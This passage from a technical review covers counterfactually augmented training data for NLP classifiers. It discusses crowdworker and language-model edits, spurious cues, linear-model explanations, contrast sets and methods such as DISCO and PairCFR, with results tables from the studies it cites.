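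Models score highly on revised reviews partly because they have learned how these workers edit. BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77% of the time, so the edits left recognisable traces. Tests on unedited text are better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues tested five models on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, and training on the mixed set gave better results than training on an equal number of originals in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter.

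Those three test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative examples. A follow-up paper, *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), balanced the labels and tested four models. Models trained on the mixed set scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by 1.7 to 10.2 points.

### Results on NLI

The results for BERT on SNLI were more mixed.

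| Training pairs | Original SNLI | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 6,600 revisions | 64.7% | 64.6% | 67.8% |
| Both (8,300) | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Models do worst on pairs with revised premises because the label changes while the hypothesis stays the same, so cues in the hypothesis point to the wrong label. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on all of SNLI scored 69.0% on original pairs but 15.4% on pairs with revised premises.

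In the mixed training set, these cues partly cancel out, as "horror" did in the reviews. Each original hypothesis appears three times, once with each label. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on this set scored 44.0% on original pairs, compared with 60.2% after training on the same number of original pairs. The 44.0% score is still above chance, so some of the cues remained.

BERT improved on revised premises but lost about four points on original SNLI. On revised hypotheses, training on the full SNLI set worked better than training on the mixture. All of these tests draw on SNLI. On MNLI, the edited data was no better than an equal amount of ordinary data, according to Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*.

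### The causal reading

The follow-up by Kaushik and colleagues uses a small linear model to explain why edits might help:

x₁ = bz + u₁, x₂ = cz + u₂, y = ax₁ + u₃

Here x₁ stands for the wording that determines the label y, such as praise, and x₂ for irrelevant wording, such as mentions of the genre. A hidden common cause, z, makes x₁ and x₂ correlated, and the u terms are independent noise. If x₁ is measured perfectly, regressing y on both features gives x₁ a weight of a and x₂ a weight of zero.

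The shortcut becomes useful when the model measures x₁ with error, because x₂ then adds information about the true value of x₁. If a, b, c and all the variances equal 1, an error with variance 1 lowers the weight on x₁ from 1 to 0.6 and raises the weight on x₂ from 0 to 0.2. Text has no measurement error as such, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of it has a similar effect.

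An editor changes x₁ to flip the label but leaves x₂ unchanged. This removes the association between x₂ and the label, so the model gains nothing from using x₂, even if it measures x₁ badly. The argument assumes that editors change everything relevant, and Joshi and He later analysed what happens when they don't.

In a second version of the model, the reviewer's opinion causes the wording, rather than the reverse. Regression then gives x₂ some weight even without measurement error. The editor has to write the review that would have existed if the opinion had been the opposite and all else the same, which again breaks the link. Kaushik and colleagues call the whole analysis speculative because real text does not divide neatly into two variables.

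### Adding noise to the edited words

The model makes the testable prediction that noise in the relevant words should push a classifier towards shortcuts and reduce its accuracy most on other kinds of text, while noise in the irrelevant words should push it away from shortcuts. In the example above, adding an error with variance 1 to x₂ as well raises the weight on x₁ from 0.6 to 0.625 and lowers the weight on x₂ from 0.2 to 0.125.

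To test this, Kaushik and colleagues took the 1,700 original training reviews and substituted random words for a growing share of the words that editors had changed. They retrained the classifiers at each step, then repeated the process with the words that editors had left alone. The table shows accuracy after all the words of one kind had been replaced.

| Model and test set | No noise | Noise in edited words | Noise in other words |
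|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, IMDb | 87.8% | 76.7% | 78.0% |
| SVM, Yelp | 79.9% | 51.5% | 81.4% |
| BERT, IMDb | 87.4% | 69.0% | 71.3% |
| BERT, Yelp | 83.7% | 52.3% | 70.1% |

The SVM behaved as predicted. Both kinds of noise lowered its accuracy by about ten points on IMDb, but only noise in the edited words lowered it on Yelp. BERT matched the prediction less well, since noise in the other words also lowered its Yelp accuracy by 13.6 points. However, its Yelp accuracy rose slightly, to about 85%, when 10% to 30% of those words were replaced.

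A sentiment classifier would be expected to do worse without the words that express sentiment, so the small effect of noise in the other words is more informative, especially as the reviews contain far more unedited words than edited ones. The contrast also depended on humans judging which words were relevant. When the relevant words were instead selected using a neural network's attention weights, the SVM's Yelp accuracy was 75.9% with noise in those words and 74.4% with noise in the rest.

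An NLI version of the experiment compared noise in the words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label with noise in the other words. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 75.6% to 53.3% with noise in the highlighted words and to 70.8% with noise in the others. This evidence is weaker because the experiment used only pairs with at least ten highlighted words. In many of these pairs, the highlighted words outnumbered the rest, so noise in the highlighted words destroyed more of the text.

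### When edits are worth buying

The IMDb and SNLI project paid workers $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per label check, and cost $10,778 in total. The automatic systems then available for flipping a review's sentiment produced less useful training data than the workers did. Whether human edits are worth the money depends on how many new examples the same budget would buy.

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied this with BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages. Workers changed up to four words of a question to flip its answer, which turned about 4,000 questions into 17,000. The researchers then defined a cost ratio r, the price of an edited question divided by the price of a new one. If a new question costs 1 unit, then C groups, each with one original and c − 1 edits, cost

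b = C(1 + (c − 1)r).

With groups of four and a budget of 1,500 units, a ratio of 0.6 yields about 2,140 questions, while a ratio of 1 yields 1,500, the same number as writing every question from scratch.

Edited questions were a better use of money than new ones when they cost at most 0.6 times as much. In that range, a RoBERTa model trained on edited questions was 9% more robust to small changes in a question and did 4.5% better on questions from another dataset. When the two kinds cost the same, they were about equally useful. Khashabi and colleagues put the actual cost ratio at 0.33, based on $0.20 per edited question and $0.60 per new one, but the $0.60 was an estimate of what such work typically costs. The two tests were also small, with 339 and 260 questions.

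For NLI, editing may not be faster than writing from scratch. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, compared writing three hypotheses from scratch with editing prefilled text. Annotators took 3 to 4 minutes per premise either way, or little more than a minute per example. Workers in the pilot for the SNLI edits took about 4 minutes per revised sentence. The comparison with the SNLI pilot is rough because the workers differed, but it gives no sign that editing saves time.

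Editing reduced shortcuts in Bowman and colleagues' data. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 40.4% when annotators wrote hypotheses by editing a copy of the premise, compared with 57.9% when they wrote them from scratch. However, RoBERTa models trained on the edited data before learning eight other language tasks averaged 69.6 on those tasks, while models trained first on the data written from scratch averaged 72.2.

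### Contrast sets

The same kind of edit can be used for testing, which needs far fewer examples. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that dataset creators make small edits to some of their test examples, usually changing the label. The edited versions of an example form its contrast set. For most of the ten datasets they tried, each edit took 1 to 3 minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples.

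Experts write these edits because they know which abilities the dataset is meant to test. They also don't see a model's predictions while editing, since edits chosen to fool one model would mostly reflect that model's weaknesses. For their training data, Khashabi and colleagues had instead asked workers to keep editing until RoBERTa was unsure of the answer.

BERT's accuracy on IMDb fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the contrast sets, while people scored about 94% on both. On DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers in a passage, a leading model's F1 score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edit right. Consistency was 77.8% on IMDb and 39.0% on DROP. A low score shows that a model has not learned the task properly, but a model can score high without having learned it, because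 no contrast set covers every possible edit.

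## Why training on edited examples often fails to transfer

Training on edited film reviews improved accuracy on product reviews and tweets, but the edited SNLI pairs have a weaker record outside SNLI. Huang and colleagues compared them with the obvious alternative, an equal number of ordinary pairs. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on more text, on three training sets:

- 8,300 pairs, made up of 1,700 SNLI originals and the crowdworkers' 6,600 revisions
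- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, sampled five times
- the 1,700 originals alone

They ran each round of training 20 times, varying the random seed, learning rate and batch size.

On MNLI, the median model trained with the revisions beat the median model trained on the originals alone, but it did no better than the median model trained on ordinary pairs, so the revisions were no more useful than extra ordinary data.

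An edited example repeats most of its original, so it adds less new language than a fresh pair does. Huang and colleagues counted the distinct words and word sequences in each set.

| Distinct items | 8,300 ordinary pairs | 1,700 originals and 6,600 revisions | 1,700 originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Two-word sequences | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| Four-word sequences | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

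The revisions doubled the number of four-word sequences in the originals. Huang and colleagues suggest that this added variety, rather than the flipped labels, may explain the gain on MNLI.

Variety cannot explain the results on negation. Models trained on the edited and ordinary sets scored similarly in most categories of two diagnostic test collections. The exception was the negation stress test, where models trained with the revisions did worse than those trained on ordinary pairs or on the originals alone. Adding 6,600 revisions had made RoBERTa easier to mislead with negation, a well-known cue. On HANS, all the models scored below 3%.

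### Editing every robust feature

Joshi and He explain these failures with their linear model. The robust features x_r have mean yμ_r, the spurious features x_s have mean yμ_s, and regression on the original data uses both.

An edit turns an example (x, y) into (x + z, −y). The ideal edit shifts the robust features by −2yμ_r, which moves them from the mean for the old label to the mean for the new one, and leaves x_s alone. In the originals, x_s has mean μ_s times the label. In the edited copies the label has changed sign but x_s has not, so its mean is −μ_s times the label. With equal numbers of originals and copies,

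Cov(x_s, y) = ½μ_s − ½μ_s = 0.

The covariance between x_s and x_r cancels in the same way, and regression then gives

w = (Σ_r⁻¹μ_r, 0),

where Σ_r is the covariance matrix of the robust features. These are the weights a developer would get by deleting the shortcut from the data.

### Editing only some of them

The result depends on the editor changing every robust feature, and a minimal edit rarely does. In one of Joshi and He's examples, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" becomes a contradiction if an editor replaces "eating" with "drinking" or "two" with "three". If all the editors change the verb, "two" appears equally often with both labels, just as "horror" did in the film reviews, and the model learns to ignore it.

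In the linear model, let x_e be the robust features that editors change and x_u the robust features they don't. The covariance between x_u and the label cancels just as it does for the shortcut features x_s, so the weights on (x_e, x_u, x_s) become (Σ_e⁻¹μ_e, 0, 0). The model therefore ignores x_u as well as the shortcut, even though x_u is real evidence for the label.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much of the evidence the edits cover. Suppose every feature has a noise variance of 1, and define the strength of a group of features as the squared length of its mean vector. Let the robust features have a total strength of 1, the spurious features also 1, and the edited robust features a. Regression then gives these weights:

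- μ_r/2 on the robust features for the ideal predictor
- μ_r/3 on the robust features and μ_s/3 on the spurious ones without edits
- μ_e/(1 + a) on the edited features alone with incomplete edits

Joshi and He measure error as the mean squared difference from the ideal predictor's output, on test data where x_s is noise unrelated to the label. Without edits, the error is 1/6. With incomplete edits, it is

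½ + a/(1 + a) − 2a/(1 + a) = (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)).

The next table shows this calculation for two values of a, along with each model's accuracy when the shortcut becomes noise and when it reverses sign.

| Training data | Error | Accuracy, shortcut is noise | Accuracy, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.17 | 76% | 50% |
| With edits, a = 0.3 | 0.27 | 71% | 71% |
| With edits, a = 0.9 | 0.03 | 83% | 83% |
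| With edits to every robust feature | 0 | 84% | 84% |

When edits cover 30% of the robust features' total strength, training on them does more harm than good if the shortcut stops predicting the label, but helps a lot if the shortcut starts predicting the wrong label. This could be one reason models trained on edited data do well on tests where a cue points to the wrong answer, and less well on ordinary text from a new source.

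The break-even point in this example is a = 0.5, for both error and accuracy. Joshi and He put it at 0.767 because their proof leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited robust features. This covariance isn't zero, since both groups of features vary with the label, and including it gives 0.5. The break-even point also depends on the shortcut. If the spurious features had a strength of 3, edits covering a quarter of the robust strength would be enough to break even.

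*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls a model's failure to use unedited features "myopia", and uses it to explain why edited examples help sentiment analysis more than natural language inference (NLI). A review's sentiment depends on relatively few features, so an editor is likely to change most of them. In NLI, the relation between two sentences can depend on a verb, a number, a place, a negation or the sentence structure, and a single edit leaves most of these unchanged.

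Sentiment models trained on edited reviews also seem to miss useful cues in sentence structure. RoBERTa trained on these reviews tended to misclassify complicated film-review sentences, such as one that begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". It classified this sentence as negative, while a model trained on the original reviews gave a 99% probability that it was positive. Editors mostly replace words and leave sentence structure unchanged, so a word like "but" looks irrelevant to the label.

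### Training on one kind of edit

Real text does not come divided into numbered features, so Joshi and He sorted the edits by perturbation type, the kind of change that flips the label. They used six types:

- *negation*, such as adding "not"
- *quantifier*, such as changing "many" to "three"
- *lexical*, replacing words with others of the same part of speech
- *insertion* of words or short phrases
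- *deletion* of words or short phrases
- *phrase replacement*, which leaves the rest of the sentence structure intact

Workers had strong habits. Phrase replacement accounts for 40% of the SNLI examples that Joshi and He sorted, and negation for 3%.

They then trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type and tested it on every type. The baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives average accuracy over five random seeds.

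| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Lexical edits | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions gave the best score on insertions, but it left RoBERTa 14 points behind the baseline on negation. No type of edit beat ordinary pairs on quantifiers or negation. Phrase replacement transferred best, probably because it is a broad category that overlaps with the others.

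Some of these differences are fragile. The negation test has only 80 examples, so a 14-point difference is about 11 examples. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of training pairs, insertions still hurt, with 57.8% on negation against 66.8% for ordinary pairs. But lexical edits and phrase replacements now both beat ordinary pairs on all six tests, although several of these leads were small. The solid finding is therefore that insertions can hurt, possibly because adding a detail to a hypothesis usually turns an entailment into a neutral pair, so a model can do well by detecting extra details without learning much about meaning.

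The harm also depends on the share of edits in the data. Joshi and He built larger training sets of 7,000 examples, of which only 10% were edits. Training with insertions then matched training on ordinary pairs on the negation test, at 77.3%, and did slightly better on the other five tests. The linear model predicts something like this. If a share p of the examples are edited copies, an unedited feature keeps 1 − 2p of its covariance with the label, which is zero when p is 50% and 80% when p is 10%. However, the shortcut also keeps 80% when p is 10%, so a small share of edits gives little protection against it.

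Training on edited examples worked better on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. Joshi and He replaced 683 of the 9,427 training questions with edits of a single type. Lexical edits raised accuracy from 65.8% to 77.4% on lexical tests, and also from 61.0% to 70.8% on quantifier tests and from 57.1% to 66.8% on insertion tests. Negation edits raised accuracy on negation and insertion tests but lowered it by two to three points on lexical and phrase tests. The test questions came from the same collection project as the edits, so part of the transfer may reflect the workers' shared style.

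### More types, more data and better pretraining

If missing perturbation types cause the problem, a more varied set of edits should transfer better even if it is no larger. Joshi and He started with 1,400 examples built around insertions, then added one type at a time without changing the total. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the number of types grew, and with all the types it was higher than with ordinary SNLI pairs. However, insertions transferred worst in the other experiment, so some of the gain may come from having fewer of them.

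Collecting more edits did not have the same effect. When Joshi and He increased the amount of NLI training data, models trained on edited examples did better on MNLI than models trained on ordinary pairs only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, their accuracy levelled off, while models trained on ordinary pairs kept improving and overtook them. New ordinary pairs keep adding new robust features, but workers who edit by habit mostly repeat the same types of edit.

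On BoolQ, edited and new questions were about equal at 1,000 examples, and adding more edited questions then made performance on another dataset worse.

Stronger pretraining can also remove the advantage. The next table compares BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI after training on equal amounts of ordinary and edited SNLI data.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Edited data |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.7% | 60.2% |
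| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 70.0% |

Joshi and He suggest that RoBERTa can already learn from the rare informative examples in ordinary data, so the edits add less. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, but the result fits the earlier comparison on film reviews, where a simple word-frequency classifier gained far more on revised reviews than BERT did.

Contrary to Joshi and He, Fan and colleagues found that edited data generally beat the same amount of ordinary data on sentiment and NLI. The only exception was on NLI, with a small network that had not been pretrained. Their RoBERTa model scored 71.0% on MNLI after training on the edited pairs, close to Joshi and He's 70.0%. The disagreement is therefore probably about how well RoBERTa does after training on ordinary pairs, which could depend on the sample and the training settings.

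### Edits that strengthen a cue

Incomplete coverage explains why a model might miss a robust feature, but not why Huang and colleagues' models became more dependent on negation. To explain that increase, Joshi and He examined the edited pairs. Contradiction was already the most common label among original SNLI pairs with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis, and the edited data raised its share further. The edited data also had a larger share of entailments than the original data among pairs where more than 90% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise.

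Joshi and He tested models on the negation stress test and on MNLI pairs that have a negation word in the hypothesis but are not contradictions, and found that the models had picked up the stronger negation cue.

| Training data | Negation stress test | MNLI pairs that oppose the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| Edited data | 49.6% | 55.7% |

Both gaps are close to eight points, with standard deviations of up to 4.6 points between runs. For word overlap, the evidence comes only from the training data, because accuracy on the misleading half of HANS was below 10% with either training set, too low to show any further decline.

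The instruction to change as little as possible probably contributed, because adding "not" is one of the shortest ways to turn an entailment into a contradiction. "Horror" lost its link to the label because editors left it in place, but editors add "not" to change the label. If they add it to 40 entailed hypotheses to make contradictions, all 40 new uses of "not" appear in contradictions. Each edit follows the instructions because the added word does change the answer, but together the edits make "not" a better shortcut across the dataset.

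Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a more general account. They argue that in a language-understanding task no single word should predict the label by itself, since even "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They then ask when editing can bring a dataset to that state. Their answer uses a quantity called edit sensitivity, which is the probability that the label changed during editing, given that the edited text contains a certain word. If words and edits are independent of one another, editing removes a word's link to the label only under one of three conditions:

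- The link did not exist in the first place.
- Editors add or remove the word in every text, which is impossible in practice.
- The edit sensitivity is one half.

If every edit flips the label, the sensitivity is 1. In the example with "not", editors could lower it to one half by also writing 40 edits that add the word without changing the label, such as turning "The man is asleep" into "The man is not awake".

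Gardner and colleagues checked this on expert-written contrast sets. The edits to IMDb reviews always changed the label, and individual words predicted the label about as strongly in the edited reviews as in the originals. For BoolQ, where the median sensitivity was 0.43, almost all the word cues disappeared. These results cover only the edited texts, so they overstate the problem for words like "horror", whose link to the label reverses in the edits and cancels out when the originals are added back. Gardner and colleagues also warn that human edits never meet their independence assumption, and they offer the one-half rule as a guideline.

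Editing does not always strengthen the negation cue. When Bowman and colleagues had annotators write NLI hypotheses by editing a copy of the premise, the strong link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared, and no strong new one replaced it. The annotators were professionals who received regular feedback, including warnings against systematic patterns.

### A similar problem in content moderation

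Edits can also make a model rely too heavily on a real feature of the task. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers for sexism and hate speech in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. Editors often make a sexist post harmless by changing its gendered words, and a model trained on such edits can learn to treat those words as evidence of sexism.

On posts from another dataset that all contained gendered words, training with edited examples raised BERT's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, averaged here over the two classes) from 0.57 to 0.65. But the share of harmless posts that it flagged also rose, from 16% to 37%. Part of this increase came from flagging more posts overall, since the share of sexist posts that it missed fell from 64% to 33%. On a platform, the wrongful flags would mainly affect people who mention their gender or report abuse.

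Training on edited examples did help in one hate speech test, where it reduced BERT's false alarms on a suite of hand-designed cases from 24% to 8%. More than half of the hate speech edits had changed emotional words, which may have taught the model to recognise friendly statements about minorities. Sen and colleagues also trained hate speech models on separate kinds of edit. Training only on edits to identity terms produced many false alarms, but mixing in general edits, such as added negations, reduced them without lowering F1.

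### Narrow edits or a flawed idea

Counterfactual augmentation can be defended on the grounds that these experiments used too limited a set of edits. In the linear model, complete edits recover the ideal predictor. In practice, results improved when Joshi and He added perturbation types and when Sen and colleagues mixed kinds of edit. Kaushik and colleagues also found that adding noise to the edited words of film reviews badly reduced accuracy on Yelp, which is evidence that editors identify robust features. Joshi and He agree, but object that editors identify too few of them.

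Fan and colleagues tried to recover the missing features by keeping the same edits and adding two penalties to the usual training loss. The first treats the originals and the edited copies as two environments and penalises a classifier that is not optimal in both, because the originals still link the unedited features to the label. The second penalises differences between the representations of an original and its copy, counting only the directions that don't affect the prediction. The penalties raised RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI from 71.0% to 72.7% and BERT's from 63.5% to 64.7%. For sentiment, BERT's average on three outside datasets rose from 88.4% to 90.1%. These gains are consistent with the diagnosis, but they are small. Fan and colleagues also note that their theory treats features as independent, although real features interact.

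The harder, practical objection is that editors cannot know when their edits cover enough of the features that decide whether one sentence entails another, because nobody has a complete list of those features. Ordinary examples add variety without such a list. Huang and colleagues conclude that if an edit takes as long to write as a new example, crowdsourced edits have no obvious value as training data, although they still recommend them for tests. They suggest that experts could direct workers towards particular heuristics, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses a language model to target word pairs that predict the label. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) and *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) instead use language models to widen the range of edits, and both report better out-of-distribution results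 than earlier methods.

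## Counterfactual examples written by language models

Crowdworkers write edits slowly and repeat the same few kinds of change, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Early systems wrote the edits but needed people to label them. Later systems used a second model for labelling, and now prompting a general-purpose model is enough to produce an edit. Checking that the edit has changed the correct answer is difficult. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic judges with people and found that even the best judges' estimates of the share of edits that had worked were off by 23 percentage points on average.

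### The DISCO pipeline

*DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents a pipeline for NLI that needs no human editors or labellers. The pipeline changes the premise and leaves the hypothesis as it is.

1. **Select examples.** Chen and colleagues chose ambiguous SNLI pairs, judged by how a model's predictions behaved during training.
2. **Choose a span.** A parser splits the premise into phrases, and the program replaces one with a blank. It does this for every phrase, because it cannot know in advance which one will flip the label.
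3. **Rewrite it.** GPT-3 sees the blanked premise, the hypothesis and a target label, and fills the blank.
4. **Discard obvious failures.** A filter removes text that copies the prompt or repeats the original sentences. It also removes edits that rely on negation words or create too much word overlap.
5. **Check the label.** A DeBERTa model already trained on four NLI datasets scores the pair before and after the edit.
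6. **Train on the rest.** This left 75,000 examples, though Chen and colleagues do not say how much of GPT-3's output they discarded. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on these examples, with or without ordinary pairs.

The check in step 5 uses the change in the probability of the target label l′,

Δ = p(l′ | P′, H) − p(l′ | P, H),

where P and P′ are the old and new premises and H is the hypothesis. Suppose the premise "A man is sleeping on a bench" contradicts "The man is awake", and GPT-3 replaces "sleeping" with "reading". If DeBERTa's probability for entailment rises from 2% to 96%, Δ is 0.94 and the edit stays.

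The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy after training on different mixtures.

| Test | 100,000 SNLI pairs | Plus 8,330 examples from the human-edited set | Plus 65,418 examples from DISCO | All 549,367 SNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI pairs with misleading hypothesis cues | 82.0% | 82.8% | 84.1% | 82.2% |
| Stress tests | 69.5% | 71.3% | 77.0% | 72.4% |
| HANS | 65.8% | 65.5% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
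| Hard MNLI pairs | 78.0% | 79.0% | 80.5% | 78.5% |
| QNLI (pairs made from SQuAD) | 73.4% | 72.8% | 77.7% | 64.5% |

The DISCO mixture beat the full SNLI training set on eight of Chen and colleagues' ten tests with less than a third of the data. This is good evidence that the gains don't come from volume alone, but the full-SNLI score comes from a single run, while the other columns report the best of five. The comparison also lacks a mixture with 65,418 extra ordinary pairs and a human-edited set as large as DISCO's. The DeBERTa filter may have contributed to the MNLI result, since its training data included MNLI. The evaluation covers only NLI, as *COFFEQA* (2026) notes.

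The more recent *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* uses GPT-5-mini to edit examples and keeps only the edits that both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash accept. The final training set had 14,631 edits, each paired with its original. Fine-tuning a small ELECTRA model on these pairs raised consistency, the share of pairs in which the model labels both versions correctly, from 63.5% to 81.0%, but accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in a fresh sample of ordinary examples on every pass through the data gave the same consistency and kept SNLI accuracy at 88.4%. However, the consistency test came from the same pipeline as the training data, so the improvement could be specific to GPT-5-mini's way of editing, and the evidence of transfer is better for DISCO's older editor.

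### Wrong labels

Wang and colleagues asked 90 native English speakers to label edits by five open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. For each model and editing method, they sampled 45 edits from each of three datasets. The label had changed in 62% to 87% of the news articles and in 42% to 73% of the film reviews. A developer who trusted the target labels could therefore mislabel more than half of the edited film reviews.

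For SNLI, the figure was 100% for every model, which is suspiciously high. Wang and colleagues think that inserted keywords swayed the annotators. Edits can also be ambiguous. In their example from the news data, Llama 3 edited a baseball report to make it business news, writing that the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters".

Compared with people, the automatic judges usually overcounted successful edits for film reviews and undercounted them for SNLI. Judges from a different model family, with no fine-tuning on the dataset, agreed with people most often. Fine-tuned judges agreed least often, although they were generally the best at the original task.

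DISCO's filter is a fine-tuned judge of this kind, but in a sample of 510 examples, annotators still gave 83.1% of DISCO's edits the intended label, compared with 82.6% of the crowdworkers' edits. About 7% of DISCO's edits kept their original label and 10% received a third one. GPT-3 did worse than the crowdworkers only at writing contradictions. It succeeded 79% of the time from entailed pairs and 76% from neutral ones, while the crowdworkers succeeded 86% of the time from both. When GPT-3 failed, it often produced a neutral pair.

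Wang and colleagues trained BERT on 500 original examples and edited versions of them, with labels from different judges. They then tested it on edits that people had labelled. For film reviews, all 35 combinations of editor and judge beat training on the originals alone, which scored 51.6%. For news, all 35 fell below the 30.7% scored by training on the originals alone.

Newer and larger models still have this problem. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, tested three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, in six languages. The models returned the text unchanged in 2.1% of NLI cases and 6.7% of topic-classification cases. Adding the models' edits to the training data raised English NLI accuracy by 1.2 to 3.0 points but lowered Swahili accuracy by 1.3 to 3.8 points, even when the training set included Swahili originals. The baselines were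 trained without extra data, so the English gains may come partly from the larger training set.

Some of these errors come from the limitations of the model editing the examples. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* that a model's ability at a task limits how well it can edit examples for that task. *iFlip* (2026) has the model revise its edits over several rounds of feedback to improve them.

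### Cues left by the generator

In their 2026 error analysis, Wang and colleagues found that language models have editing habits too, often adding "not" and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. This frequently fails to change the label. The analysis did not measure how well "not" predicts the label in the edited examples. The closest measurement comes from Proebsting and Poliak, who found that hypotheses models wrote from scratch revealed the label even more often than human-written ones. Edited examples may contain weaker cues because they keep most of the original text.

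Keeping the hypothesis fixed prevents new cues from appearing in it. In the GPT-5-mini test set, hypotheses with "nobody is" went from always being contradictions to being contradictions half the time. But every edit then changes the premise and can add new cues to it. One of the paper's examples creates a contradiction by saying that a girl poses for a picture "alone". If the editor does this often, "alone" becomes a sign of contradiction, just as "not" did in the crowdworkers' edits. Training a classifier on only the premises would detect such cues, but neither this paper nor *DISCO* reports that test.

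### Controlled, looser and relation-based edits

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built *Polyjuice* by fine-tuning GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences, each pair marked with one of eight codes for the type of change, such as negation, insertion or a change of quantifier. The user can choose the type of change by supplying a code, and can mark where the change should go. Polyjuice cannot target a particular label, so people still have to label its output, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, 40% to 63% of the edits kept the original label, depending on the task. Labelling took about 36 seconds per NLI example, including quality control, and they estimate that it took about 70% less effort than writing edits by hand.

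*NeuroCounterfactuals* drops the requirement that edits be minimal. It extracts concepts from a film review, such as "movie" and "plot devices", and constrains GPT-2 to include them in a new sentence. For a positive rewrite, it uses a GPT-2 model fine-tuned only on positive text. The new sentence keeps the subject matter but can have a completely different structure, which addresses the complaint that human editors replace words without changing the syntax.

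RoBERTa models trained on these rewrites matched or beat models trained on the output of two automatic minimal-edit methods on every test. They also beat models trained on crowdworkers' edits on most tests outside film reviews, but did worse on other human-written edits. The looseness of the rewrites may not explain all of these results, because the GPT-2 models had also learned from SST-2, a separate set of labelled film reviews. The rewrites were useful only if they stayed fairly similar to the originals.

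*Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference* (Yang, Hwang and So, 2024) uses the relations between words to determine NLI labels. The method copies a sentence to make an identical pair, then replaces a noun using the dictionary database WordNet. If the premise says "musician", a more general noun in the hypothesis ("person") gives entailment, a more specific one ("guitarist") gives neutral, and a sister term gives contradiction. All three labels therefore occur with almost complete word overlap, so overlap is no longer a useful cue. The rules make mistakes. One of the paper's examples treats "cowboy" as contradicting "musician", although a cowboy can be a musician.

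Yang and colleagues also had a T5 model write whole sentences and kept only those that a classifier labelled with high confidence. RoBERTa scored 58.5% on MNLI when trained on the small set of SNLI originals alone, and 69.7% when both kinds of augmentation were added. Yang and colleagues did not test adding an equal amount of ordinary data, which might have worked as well. In Joshi and He's experiments, RoBERTa reached 73.8% on MNLI with ordinary SNLI pairs.

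### A contrastive loss on pairs

*PairCFR* changes the training loss rather than the edits, to stop the model from relying only on the edited words. Cross-entropy encourages that reliance for much the same reason as least-squares regression does in Joshi and He's linear model. The unchanged context adds the same amount to the scores of an original and its edited copy, so only the edited words can make those scores differ.

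The method therefore combines cross-entropy with a contrastive loss:

L = λL_CL + (1 − λ)L_CE.

For an example i and another example p with the same label, the contrastive loss is

−log [exp(s_ip/τ) / (exp(s_ip/τ) + Σ_n exp(s_in/τ))],

averaged over all such p in the batch. Here s is the cosine similarity between the model's representations of two texts, n runs over the examples with a different label, and τ is a scaling constant. The loss falls when texts with the same label have similar representations and texts with different labels do not. An edited copy differs from its original in only a few words, but the other texts in the batch differ throughout, which gives the model a reason to represent the context too.

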